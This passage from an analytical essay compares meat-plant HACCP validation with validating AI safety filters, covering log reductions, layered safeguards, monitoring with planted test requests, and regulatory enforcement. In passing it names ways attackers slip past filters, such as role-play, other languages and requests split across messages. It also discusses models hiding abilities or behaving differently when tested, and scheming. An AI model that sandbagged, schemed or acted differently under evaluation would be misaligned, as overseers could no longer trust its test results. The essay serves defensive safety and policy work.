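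Other researchers are working on the gaps. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to measure tiny probabilities with fewer samples, by sampling from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model and correcting for the difference. The method needs access to the model's weights, which a developer has but an outside tester usually doesn't, and it relies on an AI grader that can be wrong. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains AI agents so that their worst failures lie closer to the forecast line. Food producers can't change Salmonella in this way, but a model whose failures are predictable may still fail often.

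OpenAI simulates deployment to estimate how common a behaviour will be, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this method loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the field "still in its infancy". For now, a developer could reasonably use a forecast to add about one log to what it has measured against a fixed set of attacks. It should then leave a margin of at least one log, because forecasts are usually off by about that much.

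### The hardest attack and the conditions of the test

Food laboratories can rely on heat-resistant strains because strains can be ranked roughly on a single scale of heat resistance. Attacks on an AI filter can't be ranked this way, so passing the hardest known test doesn't guarantee passing easier ones. A filter that stops an elaborate role-playing trick may miss a plain question in Welsh.

An outside institute could make up for some of this by keeping a secret reference set of attacks. It would add each new technique that beat any developer's filter and retire those that no longer work, much as FSIS dropped the Senftenberg strain from its suggestions. It would also run every attack against the model with the filter switched off, since an attack that fails without the filter can't be used to test it. Microbiologists leave some inoculated food uncooked for the same reason.

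A safeguard's score should come from its weakest category. Collman and colleagues point out that against an adversary, covering 99% of possible attacks can mean succeeding 1% of the time, because attackers look for the attacks that aren't covered. If a filter stops 99.99% of requests in nine categories and 90% in the tenth, its average is about 99%, but anyone who finds the tenth gets through on one try in ten. The poultry plants whose products were recalled made a similar mistake when they averaged their temperature readings.

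The validation chain next needs a list of critical operating parameters. The maker of Lebanon bologna relied on a study that used narrow glass tubes, and an AI developer can likewise rely, without noticing, on a study whose conditions differ from its own.

| Condition in the test | Change that could invalidate the result |
|---|---|
| Model version | An update makes the model better at answering vague hints |
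| Filter version and threshold | Staff loosen the threshold to reduce false alarms |
| Languages | Users write in a language that the testers left out |
| Tools | The assistant gains the ability to write files, and the filter reads only the chat |
| Length | An attacker spreads one request over fifty messages |
| Account rules | Banned users can open new accounts within minutes |

Developers record most of these things somewhere, but they rarely specify in published reports which ones a result depends on. Bloomfield and Rushby count this kind of record-keeping among the minimum requirements for trusting any system, because without it nobody knows which system the evidence describes.

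Developers usually combine several safeguards, but they can add their log reductions only if the safeguards fail independently. If two filters each miss 1% of requests independently, together they miss 1 in 10,000, or 4 logs. If half of the requests that get past one filter also get past the other, the pair misses 1 in 200, or 2.3 logs. McDermid and colleagues warn of such shared failures when two safeguards come from the same training data or the same underlying model, which is common. Bloomfield and Rushby say that using different kinds of safeguard almost certainly helps, but that it is very hard to prove by how much. FSIS advises a plant that combines an antimicrobial spray with cooking to measure the total reduction after both steps, and the same advice applies to AI safeguards.

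### From the test to live traffic

A meat plant has 90 days to show that its oven performs as the study describes. A developer would have to show that its filter is running wherever people use the model, which may include its own app, business customers' software and other companies' cloud services. If a route carrying 1% of the dangerous requests bypasses the filter, the whole system can't achieve more than a 2-log reduction, just as a spray that misses a tenth of the carcass can't achieve more than a 1-log reduction. The developer could check by sending test requests through every route. Companies already release models in stages, starting with trusted customers, so they could run these tests during the early stages.

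Planted requests could also supply the daily reading. Suppose the developer sends 3,000 new ones each day, the filter normally misses 1 in 10,000 of them, and the written limit is one miss a day. A filter working normally would exceed the limit on about 4% of days, or roughly once a month. If somebody changed a setting and the miss rate rose to 1 in 500, the filter would exceed the limit on 98% of days, so the reading would almost always catch the fault within a day. The reading can't show whether the filter still meets its 5-log target, and it won't detect attacks that nobody has thought to plant.

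Two other measurements could supplement it. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real requests, which would show the model drifting towards a failure before one happened. McDermid and colleagues propose treating every safeguard intervention as an incident, so that a developer with several layers of safeguards can act when the first fails and the others still hold. Both would give early warning, as the chicken plant's operating target does.

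The daily record would list the versions and thresholds in use, how many requests were planted and how many were missed, the time, and the name of the person responsible. Khan thinks published reports are the part of OpenAI's blueprint that Congress could adopt fastest, because developers already produce them. But under the blueprint, a developer would write its own report and decide what to redact, and the auditor would only check whether the developer had followed its own framework. Khan proposes a fixed list of contents and an unredacted copy for the regulator.

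When a reading is bad, the plant holds whatever it has cooked since the last good reading, but a developer can't take back an answer that someone has already read. If the service handles 10 million conversations a day and staff check the filter hourly, a failed check puts about 417,000 conversations in doubt. Until the filter is repaired, the developer can return to the last version that passed or block the whole subject. It can then run the repaired filter over the stored conversations, ban the accounts that got dangerous answers and warn the authorities. Because harm may begin before any of these steps, frequent checks matter more for a filter than for an oven.

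The rule for responding to a bad reading needs to be written before the reading occurs. Collman and colleagues criticised Anthropic for removing from its framework a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic still paused its releases in November 2026, but did not publish a measurable criterion.

The last link is re-validation. According to Behrens and Özcan, developers in 2024 promised new tests after a two-, four- or sixfold increase in the effective computing power behind a model. Those rules were designed to catch new abilities in the model. A filter needs a new test whenever any condition in the table above changes, even if the change is as small as a new tool. Most changes would need only an automatic rerun of the reference set, but a new model would also need fresh human attackers.

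### Bacteria don't read the safety plan

An obvious objection to this approach is that attackers, unlike Salmonella, deliberately adapt to the safeguard. They study a filter, share what works and try again, so a miss rate measured on last month's attacks may mean little for this month's. Food has milder versions of the problem. Bacteria that warm slowly become harder to kill, and new strains appear, but they don't spread because they survived one particular oven.

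The best reply is to treat a filter's validation as temporary. A developer could give each result an expiry date, measure how many hours a skilled team needs to break the filter as well as how many prompts fail, and revalidate when someone finds a new technique. The monitoring, the record and the deviation rule would then still work, because they don't depend on attackers' methods staying the same. The extrapolation would remain unjustified, because no evidence currently supports a 5-log claim against attackers who adapt.

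The speed at which AI models are replaced is a lesser problem. An oven may last twenty years and a leading model a few months, so a long validation file could be out of date before anyone finishes it. McDermid and colleagues conclude that safety cases for AI have to be dynamic. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) go further and object to a proposal to turn successful safety arguments into fixed rules, because the strength of a safety case is that it fits one system in one setting. They also think that most safety cases for AI start too late. They argue that aircraft are safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout the design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

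Fixed limits and flexible arguments can probably coexist, as they do in HACCP, where each plant argues for its own limit and then has to meet it. Feakins and colleagues are open to something similar, and would like AI to have an equivalent of safety integrity levels, the graded targets that industrial engineers assign to a protective system according to how much risk it has to remove. As an example of risk reduction, they cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut scheming by AI models from over 10% to under 1%. In food safety terms, this is a reduction of a little over 1 log, and somebody still has to decide whether the remaining rate is acceptable.

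The objection about unbounded harm is harder to answer. Collman and colleagues observe that even the worst bridge collapse won't kill a billion people, while AI developers themselves discuss human extinction. The formula for R depends on the tolerated number of dangerous answers, which shrinks as the harm from one answer grows. If a single answer could start a pandemic, a regulator might tolerate only 0.0001 a year. The safeguard in the example would then need 8 logs of reduction. Showing that would take 300 million independent trials without a dangerous answer, which no developer could produce.

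Kaur concludes that in such cases people should stop asking for bigger tests and rely on other evidence. Feakins and colleagues give the example of removing dangerous material about biological weapons from the training data, so that the model has less to reveal when the filter fails. Bloomfield and Rushby would add a simple, separate guard that engineers can verify thoroughly, and plans for recovering after a failure. Developers can still use a validation chain to learn how much of the protection comes from the filter. But the chain can't justify a release by itself when one failure would be a catastrophe, and presenting it that way would be misleading.

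Finally, a model may behave differently when somebody is testing it. Collman and colleagues expect highly capable models to hide their abilities in tests, so that a poor score shows only the least a model can do. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) offers a small piece of evidence from downloadable models. The study gave the same 20 items to two versions of a model, one before and one after the training that turns it into an assistant. Sometimes it presented the items as an evaluation, which reduced harmful answers more in the assistant version. The effect was statistically significant, but with only 20 items its true size could easily be smaller or larger.

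Running more trials doesn't solve this. Kaur shows that if a model detects the test and follows one policy throughout, all the results together carry no more information than that policy does. A million clean answers would then be closer to one observation than to a million. Planting unmarked test requests in real traffic helps, and so does relying on a filter separate from the model, because a small classifier is much less likely to tell a test from a customer. The objection still mostly applies to safeguards meant to stop the model itself from misbehaving, so the chain suits filters against human misuse much better.

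### Who would check the limit

HACCP works partly because an inspector can take the temperature and stop production. Khan finds much less ability to measure and enforce in OpenAI's blueprint. A federal centre would have to evaluate each leading model before release, but it couldn't block one, and a developer could release its model if the evaluation wasn't finished by a deadline. There are not yet methods for measuring some of the risks, or accredited assessors to carry out the yearly audits. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a regime in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

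Khan's main worry is that Congress could cancel state laws such as California's before the measurements exist, which could leave years with neither. Since only about five companies develop leading models, Khan suggests that a government team might test them faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. The same team could keep the secret set of attacks and set the number of logs. Meat regulators took about twenty years from writing their rule to checking the full validation requirements, even though they began with a target and a cooking table that most plants could already use.
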